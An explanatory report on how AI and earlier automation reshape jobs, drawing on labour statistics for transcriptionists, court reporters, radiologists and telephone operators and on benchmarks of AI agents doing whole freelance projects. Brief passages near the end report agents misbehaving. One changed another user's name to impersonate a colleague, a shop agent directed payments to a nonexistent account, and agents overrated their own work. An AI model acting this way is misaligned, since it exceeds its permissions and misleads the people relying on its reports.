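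### How firms can remove what holds a job together

Firms can redesign work so that the connections between tasks matter less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed that a firm can earn more by regrouping tasks if its workers must spend a fixed part of their time on tasks that a machine could do almost for free. Without regrouping, the firm loses whatever the workers could have produced in that time. Demirer and colleagues likewise expect the larger and longer-lasting effects of AI to come from reorganising production.

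Imas describes "dark warehouses" outside the United States that run around the clock with very little human labour because their owners designed them for machines from the start. A robot that works around people in an ordinary warehouse must cope with blocked aisles and misplaced boxes. In a warehouse built for robots, much of that work never arises, so nobody has to automate it.

Handing work over can also become easier. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which pay depends on the most expert task in a job. A firm that gives easy tasks to an expert pays an expert's wage for them, but if it gives them to someone else, that person has to work out what the expert already knew. Machines with standardised interfaces lead firms to split jobs, because other workers can use the machines' output without the expert's knowledge. AI that makes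 handovers easier can also change which tasks are grouped together, even if it automates none of them. On the helpline, a good summary of each call might cut the catching-up time from 14 minutes to one. According to Markus' Academy, Garicano considers unbundling a bigger threat to workers than automation.

Gans finds that keeping a senior job's tasks together can eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law firm might have a partner who plans cases and a junior who reviews documents. If AI can review the documents but only the partner knows enough about a case to direct and check it, the firm adds the review to the partner's job and eliminates the junior's.

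The data show some sign of this. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the evidence on AI and jobs mixed, but cites payroll records in which employment of early-career workers fell in the more exposed occupations. Such losses may also do damage later, since partners start out as juniors. *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* models workers who learn on the job before becoming managers. In the model, cheaper technology makes people better off in an economy where they learn a lot at work, but can cause a "human-capital trap" in one where they learn little.

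Finally, AI keeps improving while jobs adjust. Garicano uses the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability an AI needs to complete a task without human help, and he expects it to be higher for messier work. He compares cruise control, which still needs a driver, with a fully autonomous car, which does not. A bundle of tasks that protects a worker from this year's AI may not protect them from next year's. The models above predict what happens at a given level of ability, but a firm that takes three years to reorganise has to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

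### When tools take over 30 of 40 hours

Suppose four people at a firm each do the same 40-hour job, and tools start doing 30 of those hours for each person. That leaves ten hours per job, or 40 hours in total. If the firm can pool the remaining work, one person can do it all, and three of the four posts are lost even though no job has been fully automated.

The loss depends on whether the hours can be pooled. If the remaining ten hours are spent greeting patients at four clinics that open at the same time, each clinic still needs somebody. Pooling may also require one person to learn the details of four sets of clients. If that adds five hours per set, the work comes to 60 hours, and the firm needs one and a half people.

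The number of posts cut also depends on whether the tools save three quarters of the hours or handle three quarters of the cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of governance reviews, points out that the cases left to people may take more work than average. Suppose each job consists of 40 cases and the tools handle the 30 easiest. If the ten hard ones already took two hours each, 20 hours of work remain per job. That makes 80 hours across the four jobs, enough for two posts, so two are cut instead of three.

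Lower prices may bring in new customers. To keep all four posts, the firm has to sell four times as much. How likely this is depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity e,

new sales / old sales = (old price / new price)ᵉ

If wages make up the whole price, the tools are free, and the firm passes on all of the saving, the price falls to a quarter of its original level. An elasticity of 1 is then enough to keep everyone employed. If wages are only half of the price, it falls by 37.5%, and the elasticity has to be nearly 3. Imas uses 1 as the dividing line between hiring and layoffs, which is right for the simple case but too optimistic for a firm with large non-labour costs.

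The four people might also keep their jobs if they use the extra time to do the remaining work better and customers are willing to pay for it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar suggestion in May 2026, saying that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. Gans replies that lawyers in that position might have less legal work to do, so clients would need fewer of them. The firm could also move people to other projects. *The Last Human Gate* therefore measures the labour needed for a comparable amount of work, and doesn't count every hour saved as a step towards job losses.

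## What happened to jobs whose main task was automated

Economists' models of bundled jobs make different predictions about what happens when a machine takes over the central task, but some occupations have already gone through this. A narrow tool now does most transcription, and two occupations built on transcription have fared very differently.

### Medical transcriptionists

A doctor dictates a report after seeing a patient, and a medical transcriptionist turns the recording into text. The job description in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* still began by mentioning a headset and a foot pedal. The United States had about 90,000 medical transcriptionists then, and by 2025 fewer than half of those jobs were left.

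| Year | Medical transcriptionists | Average change per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 90,380 | – |
| 2011 | 76,570 | −2.7% |
| 2020 | 49,530 | −4.7% |
| 2025 | 42,000 | −3.2% |
| 2035 (projected) | 40,200 | −0.4% |

The 2011 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, and the 2020 figure comes from a later release of the same survey. The last two figures come from the Bureau's projections, which also count self-employed people, so the number of employees has fallen slightly more than the table shows.

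The remaining medical transcriptionists mostly correct drafts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, speech recognition software usually prepares the first version, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and fixes the errors. Transcriptionists also look for missing or contradictory information that could harm a patient, and enter the report in the electronic record. The doctor then reviews and approves it. Some transcriptionists still type reports from scratch, but this is now less common.

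Speech recognition reduced the employment of medical transcriptionists in two ways. It let each transcriptionist handle more reports by correcting a draft instead of typing the whole report. If correcting a draft takes ten minutes and typing the report took twenty, half as many people can handle the same number of reports. It also let doctors document a visit as it happened, without a transcriptionist.

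Electronic records also contributed to the fall in employment. A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them. Federal surveys found that about one in ten hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008, and more than eight in ten had one by 2015. Doctors could then type notes or pick entries from menus themselves, which reduces dictation even without speech recognition. Employment fell fastest from 2011 to 2020, a period that overlaps with this change and mostly predates the best current transcription models.

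Outsourcing is another cause of the decline. Between 2005 and 2011, the number of transcriptionists at general hospitals fell from 39,650 to 29,200, while the number at business support firms rose from 8,260 to 14,840. Many of the jobs that hospitals lost may have moved to American contractors. Work that went to contractors abroad, in India for example, would appear only as a loss. By 2025 hospitals employed about 4,600 transcriptionists, which was 11% of the total and almost 90% fewer than in 2005. These counts don't show how much of the total decline is due to each cause, but attributing all of it to speech recognition overstates the tool's effect.

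The move to contractors also hurt pay. In 2005, hospitals and business support firms paid transcriptionists nearly the same, $14.55 and $14.31 an hour on average. In 2025, median pay was $46,750 a year in hospitals but $33,280 in administrative and support services, the broader category that includes transcription companies. The median for the whole occupation rose 39% over those twenty years, from $29,080 to $40,410, while consumer prices rose about 65%.

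The projection of 40,200 transcriptionists in 2035 looks optimistic. If employment kept falling as fast as it did from 2005 to 2020, about 4% a year, there would be 28,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 6,200 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. Employers could make the larger cut with few dismissals by leaving about one in five of these openings unfilled, and people hoping to enter the occupation would then bear much of the loss.

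### Court reporters and captioners

A court reporter also turns speech into text. O*NET's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* rates providing transcripts at the request of judges, lawyers or the public 100 out of 100 for importance. The official statistics combine court reporters with simultaneous captioners, who write out live speech for television viewers and people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

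Employment in this group has hardly changed. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for: Court Reporters*, a commercial copy of older official figures, gives 19,600 jobs in 2016, under a different occupation code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* gives 17,700 for 2024, and the Bureau's latest table gives 19,900 for 2025 and projects the same number for 2035. A real increase of 12% between 2024 and 2025 seems unlikely, and estimates are probably imprecise for such a small occupation, in which about a quarter of the workers are self-employed. Still, the figures show no fall like the one among medical transcriptionists. Median pay, at $72,420 in 2025, is also much higher than for medical transcriptionists.

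Court reporters and medical transcriptionists use similar tools, so the difference has to come from the rest of their work. A court reporter is usually present when people speak, and can ask a witness to repeat an answer if a cough hides whether it was "I did" or "I didn't". A medical transcriptionist who gets a recording hours after it was made can only flag the gap or guess. Court reporters also note who is speaking, describe gestures, read testimony back on request and index exhibits.

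Court reporters are responsible for the official record, and many states require them to have a licence or a professional certificate. Medical transcriptionists need neither, and the doctor approves their reports, so a hospital can drop the transcriptionist and still have someone who knows what the report should say. A court that dropped its reporter would have to find somebody else to vouch for the transcript, and the lawyers would be poor candidates because each represents one side.

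Even so, court reporters' main skill may be losing value. Some reporters use a stenotype, a keyboard on which they press several keys at once to keep up with speech. Others run a digital recorder, take notes on who is speaking, and sometimes transcribe the recording later. If courts switched from stenotypes to recorders, a stenographer's years of training would count for much less, but the number of court reporters could stay the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects courts to still need reporters to review and edit transcripts produced by software, which is also what most medical transcriptionists now do.

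Federal rules that require captions on television and elsewhere are the main protection for captioners' jobs. An ageing population also increases demand for live captioning at lectures and doctors' appointments. But the rules don't necessarily require a person to write the captions, so this protection may weaken as software improves. Because the employment figures count captioners and court reporters together, a loss of captioning jobs wouldn't show if courts hired as many reporters.

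### Software that drafts the doctor's note

Newer products record the consultation, so the doctor doesn't have to dictate. One component transcribes the conversation, and a language model drafts a clinical note from the transcript, which the doctor reads, corrects and signs. These products connect two of the tools discussed here, transcription and text generation, although the text generator is now a broad model rather than simple autocompletion.

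*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each doctor was assigned to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual for two months. Doctors with Nabla reduced the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Doctors with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear reduction.

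These savings are small, about eight or nine minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes at four and a half minutes each. One reason is that the doctors used the software in only about a third of their visits, while the comparison covers all of them. The saving per visit was probably larger when they used it, but they may have chosen the visits that suited it best, so using it for every patient wouldn't necessarily triple the benefit.

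Afshar and colleagues ran the other trial at the University of Wisconsin with 66 doctors and other practitioners. The participants started using a product called Abridge at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. Abridge saved them about half an hour of documentation a day and reduced exhaustion. The two trials used different products, participants and measures, so it isn't clear why this saving was so much larger.

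Errors limit how much a clinic can rely on these drafts. The doctors in Los Angeles reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild safety incident. A draft can also contain invented text and mistakes that read naturally, as transcription programs produce both. Someone who was in the room has to read each draft, which reduces the time saved.

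The software augments the doctor's work by speeding up one task among many, but the doctor still has to examine the patient, make a diagnosis and write a prescription. It replaces a transcriptionist who used to type that doctor's reports, because there is no dictation left to type. The trials measured only the effects on doctors.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

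The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 28,700 radiologists in 2025 and projects 29,600 in 2035. That 3.4% increase is close to the average for all occupations and to the figure for family doctors, so the bureau expects neither a collapse nor a boom. In a July 2026 talk that Markus' Academy summarised, Luis Garicano described radiology as one of the best-paid specialties, with record hiring. In a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress, Deena Mousa put radiologists' average pay at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, and reported that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year.

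Mousa counted more than 700 radiology products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Most do one task on one kind of image, such as detecting a bleed in a brain scan. A radiologist checking a scan for a suspected bleed may also notice a tumour that nobody asked about, and a hospital would need a great many narrow tools to detect everything a radiologist might find. Tools also often perform worse when they are moved to a hospital with different scanners or patients.

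Garicano argues that radiologists have kept their jobs because their work also includes talking to patients, advising surgeons and deciding hard cases. Mousa cites a study in which reading images took up only about a third of their time. If so, a tool that halved reading time would free about a sixth of the working week. Demand for scans can also rise. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans faster, but doctors ordered more of them.

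These explanations are plausible, but radiology is weaker evidence about automation than people often assume. In most hospitals a radiologist still reads every scan, with or without software, so nobody has yet automated the main task. The case is good evidence that high scores on narrow image tests didn't lead to automation within ten years, but it doesn't show how many radiologists a hospital would keep if software could read all its scans unaided. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

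### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are a clearer case because a machine took over their central task. They connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard. Mechanical switches let callers dial the number themselves.

In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network, city by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, uses this staggered rollout to compare cities that had just switched to dialling with cities that hadn't.

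Most of the operators' jobs in a city disappeared after the switch. Ten years later, the women who had held them were more likely than operators elsewhere to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation. Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, because employment grew in office work, such as typing, and in services, such as restaurants.

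Telephone operators' work took decades to automate. An inventor had patented an automatic switch by 1891, but AT&T began adopting such machines in quantity only around 1920 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. In another paper, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the connections between the operators' work and the rest of the company. Although the machine could do the operators' narrow task, AT&T also had to change its equipment, billing, telephone numbers and customers' habits, which had all developed around the manual switchboard.

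The Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts 3,500 telephone operators and projects that there will be 2,500 in 2035. It counts 105,600 public safety telecommunicators, who take emergency calls, and projects 109,500 in 2035. Both jobs involve answering telephones, but telecommunicators also have to work out what has happened, decide what help to send and keep frightened callers talking.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that incumbents suffer more than entrants. It follows employment in 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year.

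But the two studies measure different things. Feigenbaum and Gross asked whether young women found any job. The payroll data cover employment in particular occupations at a fixed set of firms, so a young person who becomes a nurse because they can't find a junior programming job counts as a loss among programmers. Researchers also disagree about the cause. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age whether or not firms encouraged the use of AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

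### How many occupations automation has eliminated

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen checked which of the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in 2010. Most did. Some had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He attributed only the disappearance of elevator operators mainly to automation.

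This count helps correct forecasts in which whole occupations vanish every few years, but it tracks job titles, and a title can remain after nearly all its workers are gone. Telephone operator still counts as a surviving occupation with 3,500 workers. So does medical transcriptionist, although more than half of those jobs have gone. The count also leaves out occupations that appeared and disappeared between the two dates, and it doesn't measure changes in the work people with the same title do.

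The result also depends on the period studied. Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work from the 1970s, yet the number of tellers grew for decades. Each branch needed fewer tellers and so was cheaper to run, which led banks to open more branches. Teller numbers later fell from more than half a million in 2010 to 339,200 in 2025, after customers moved to banking online. A researcher writing in 2010, before most of that decline, could reasonably have concluded that tellers' jobs were safe.

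### What the shrinking jobs have in common

The latest projections of the Bureau of Labor Statistics put several of these occupations side by side:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected for 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34.4% |
| Telephone operators | 3,500 | 2,500 | −27.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |
| Bank tellers | 339,200 | 294,500 | −13.2% |
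| Medical transcriptionists | 42,000 | 40,200 | −4.4% |
| Court reporters and captioners | 19,900 | 19,900 | −0.1% |
| Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | 75,400 | +2.0% |
| Radiologists | 28,700 | 29,600 | +3.4% |
| Medical secretaries | 979,000 | 1,026,100 | +4.8% |

In the jobs that shrank most, the customer wanted only the output of the central task. Telephone callers, for example, needed the operator only to connect them. Typists and data entry keyers produce a text or table, and someone else decides what to do with it. These jobs are weak bundles, meaning that their tasks are easy to separate.

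A job with many duties can still lose workers when its main task is automated. Besides transcribing, medical transcriptionists interpret jargon, protect confidential information and catch mistakes that could injure a patient. Their numbers fell anyway because doctors were already there to do the checking. Whether a job survives may therefore depend on whether someone else in the organisation can take on each remaining duty. In a courtroom, usually nobody else can, at least under present rules.

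Demand can outweigh all of this. Medical and legal secretaries both type as part of their work, but medical secretary jobs are projected to grow by 4.8% and legal secretary jobs to shrink by 5.2%. The two jobs differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the growth of health care, where an ageing population needs more appointments, letters and test results.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases chosen because their outcomes were already known, so it would be rash to treat it as a law. The projections are also weaker evidence than the past figures. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. The bureau has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries, so it adjusts its projections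 only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change.

The historical cases are also limited because all the machines in them were narrow. A mechanical switch could connect calls but couldn't type a letter, so a young woman who would once have become an operator could become a typist. Automation took decades to reach typing, and it required a different machine, but typists are now at the top of the table of projected losses. No occupation in these records has faced a system that could learn both jobs, as well as how to handle the restaurant's bookings and the clinic's telephone. Such a system might reach all of this work within a few years.

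## How AI systems perform when given a whole project

Researchers test how much of a job a broader system could do alone by giving an AI agent a complete project and comparing the result with a professional's.

Testing an AI system on a whole project covers work that a test of one skill leaves out. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe a project in which the client supplied photographs of a set of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer who did it reported spending 60 hours on it. A test of one skill might supply the photographs and score only the shape of the 3D model. To complete the project, an agent also has to plan the animations, keep the earbuds looking the same in all of them, save everything in a format the client can open, and notice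 its own mistakes before delivery. If it fails at any of these, the client may reject all of the work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The earbuds project is one of 240 in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects, discarded incomplete or unsuitable ones, and added some from outside Upwork. Each project in the final set consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

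The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio editing, data analysis and game development. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out physical work and projects whose success takes months to measure. A score of 100% would therefore not mean that AI could do all remote work.

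Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. They judge the work as a whole, because in early trials a design could satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

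The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agreed on which projects passed, because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers did audit every piece of work that the evaluators had accepted.

Manus, the best agent at launch, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The researchers sorted the reasons for rejection in roughly 400 evaluations. About 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

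Many of these failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking around a building or playing a game. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

### Results since the launch

The best score has risen quickly. The October and November figures below come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard as of 10 November 2026.

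| Model | When reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
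| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5 a completion rate of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

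Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and Astra, for example, differ by one project out of 240. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for a score of 15.8% and about six for a score of 41.3%. The rise from Manus to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI systems still struggle most with projects that have many files that must match, such as building plans or a 3D house that must look right from every side. They also often fail at programming projects.

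### Better equipment and a second agent

Part of the improvement may come from the resources given to the agents. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an earlier spending limit of $30 per project. Brand and Burnham report that the first tests also had a one-hour time limit, and that the agents' computers lacked most of the software they needed. Some agents had to use Google's Veo to make videos, and it rendered text inaccurately, so a weakness in one component limited the whole system.

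By mid-2026, agents were tested under much better conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where the project needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. These included Blender for 3D work, Audacity for sound and LibreOffice for documents. The agent could take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to check the result. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

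The testers also added a critic agent, because the agents doing the work tended to be too optimistic about it. Once the first agent completes the project, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work, and the two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that adding the critic improved the results and made extra spending more useful.

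The effect of the models is hard to separate from the effect of these changes. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are the best pair to compare, because both ran in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the same programs. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects, but it could spend three times as much.

The spending limit also caps the average cost of a success. For Fable 5, the limit was $36,000 across the 240 projects, or about $950 for each of the 38 it completed acceptably. For Opus 4.8, it was $12,000, or $600 for each of its 20. Freelancers charged $633 on average, so the savings at that stage may have been small. A client would also have to identify the 38 acceptable projects among the 240. The evaluators needed about 11 minutes per project at launch, but they had a professional's version for comparison, which a client who hires an AI usually lacks.

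Mazeika and colleagues do measure savings, with a figure they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest successful method for each project) / (cost with people only)

The autoflation formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which matters most when the automation rate is low. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 by hand, and an agent costs $20 to run on each but succeeds only at the first. The cheapest successful methods cost $20 + $200 + $700 = $920, so autoflation is 8%. A client who didn't know which project would succeed, and tried the agent on all three, would spend $60 on the agent and $900 on people, a saving of only 4%.

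### Long projects

In METR's tests, mostly on software, agents failed more often on tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long the freelancer had needed, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly as that time increased.

The likely reason is that the projects vary so much. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, and a person can try out a computer game in minutes, but the models of mid-2026 could do neither well. They could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. When projects involve different kinds of work, the hours they take a person depend partly on how slow people are at each kind.

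This result is less certain than the contrast with METR suggests. Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 20 projects, which leaves only a few successes in each group, so a moderate fall in the success rate could easily go unnoticed. The freelancers also reported their own hours.

### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opened the agent's work and the professional's in real applications and assessed whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about the same share of four earlier models' projects as human evaluators did, roughly 3%. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

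| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated both rates by more than a factor of two. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two versions of an agent.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover the mismatch, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

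The same weakness probably affects the critic in the loop. A critic that checks the picture without opening the 3D file will approve the work too soon, and the agent will stop revising. For the same reason, a firm can't safely replace the person at the end of a chain with another AI that misses the same errors as the one that did the work.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other tests cover ordinary office work. OpenAI built GDPval from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to write a quote for a client from a price list and international standards. The company Mercor built APEX-Agents from the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham compare both with the RLI:

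| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Experts devised them | Experts devised them and made them harder for AI |
| Usual output | Images, video, sound, 3D models | Office documents | A written answer |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is necessary | Only what is necessary | Many irrelevant files as well |
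| Grading | Experts compare it with a person's work | Experts compare it with a person's work | An AI checks it against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

An agent in APEX-Agents has to find the information it needs. For example, one task is to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using folders that also contain another client's papers and other countries' privacy laws. This is closer to office work, though nobody knows how closely the invented folders resemble real ones. The experts also rewrote tasks to make the models fail, so the tasks may be harder than a banker's or lawyer's usual work.

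The gap between 74% and 4% is evidence of how much a result depends on the choice of test. Both figures date from the same month and count ties with the professional as successes. GDPval's tasks are shorter and rely more on text, which is easier for language models than video or 3D design. About 5% of them have also become easier with time because they are set at a moment that has passed, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. One such task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025.

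GPT-5.2 Pro set the GDPval record of 74%, and Opus 4.6 set the APEX-Agents record of 30%. Both models now have successors, and the best RLI score is about ten times what it was in February, so neither record is a good guide to what current models could score.

### Whether full marks would mean automation

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three tests wouldn't show that AI could automate a profession. In each test, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions, works alone and delivers its work once. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. An employee also has to know the firm's policies and keep track of several pieces of work at once. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents did get perfect scores, people would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning them, delegating them and checking the results, much as programmers already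 do with coding agents.

The objection is strongest for jobs with a lot of contact between people and weaker for freelance work, which often arrives as a brief and a folder of files. If an agent could complete every project in the RLI at a lower price than a freelancer, some clients would stop hiring people for that kind of project, regardless of the effect on office employees.

The usual reply is that progress is too fast for present limits to matter much. The Center for AI Safety claims that the RLI score doubles about every three months, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year fits that rate. Its newsletter, *AISN #76*, also cites EdgeBench, a test from the Chinese company ByteDance. EdgeBench measures how quickly models improve with practice on tasks where old and new models do about equally well at the first attempt. ByteDance found that the speed of learning also doubled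 every three months.

This improvement is a good reason to doubt that agents will stay bad at freelance projects just because they were bad at them in 2025. The rate can't keep doubling for long, though, since one more doubling would bring it to 83% and a second would exceed 100%. The improvement also doesn't answer Brand and Burnham's objection, because they already assume a perfect score. The EdgeBench result is more relevant to it, because an employee has to learn on the job, but the EdgeBench tasks are still tests and not a position at a real firm.

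Epoch AI has since tested agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the researchers judged their work by the standards they expect of colleagues. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, and the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points.

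An agent can score 65% here without completing 65% of the projects. A research article with sound figures and a wrong conclusion may earn most of the points, but an editor can't publish it. Someone has to find and fix what is wrong or missing, which can take more time than the agent saved. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a small sample.

A later round included stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 is also the model that completed 41.3% of the RLI projects. A model can therefore score best on a wide range of tests and still be unable to replace a particular employee.

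### Agents that hold a continuing role

A job also lasts longer than a project. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent searched for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

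The agent's handling of discounts would have worried an employer most. It gave Anthropic employees a discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed out the problem, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. No single sale was difficult, but the agent didn't retain what it had learned. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better record-keeping tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk the agent into bad deals.

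*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents in a simulated software company where language models played their coworkers. The best agent in the first tests completed 24% of 175 tasks. When one agent couldn't find the person it needed to question in the company's chat system, it changed another user's name to that person's. The models tested are several generations old, and current ones would surely score higher. But the failures involve memory, persuasion and missing colleagues, which a project with one fixed brief doesn't test.

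### What the results mean for the three views

Every agent in these tests is a general language model that chooses its tools, so the results are weak evidence that connected narrow tools can do a whole project. In the mid-2026 RLI tests, all three models had the same 30 or so programs, but their automation rates ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. Most of that difference must come from the models, their agent software and their budgets. A fixed program with the same tools could hardly interpret 240 unrelated briefs.

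The agent and its critic have separate roles, as Drexler's services would, but so far both are broad models rather than narrow components.

The view that training on one task can produce general ability has more support, because the same model can edit sound, write a report and program an interactive chart without developers building a separate system for each. This support is limited because the models' later training may have included work much like these projects.

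That possibility also matters to people who, like Chollet, separate skill from the ability to learn. Mazeika and colleagues expect an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" to have much of people's general ability, and so to be able to take on new jobs as they arise. Overfitting would mean learning existing kinds of project in a way that didn't carry over to new ones. The RLI keeps 230 of its projects private, which prevents models from memorising them, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar floor plans and advertisements. To tell general ability from overfitting, the testers would need commissions of a kind that didn't exist when the model was trained.
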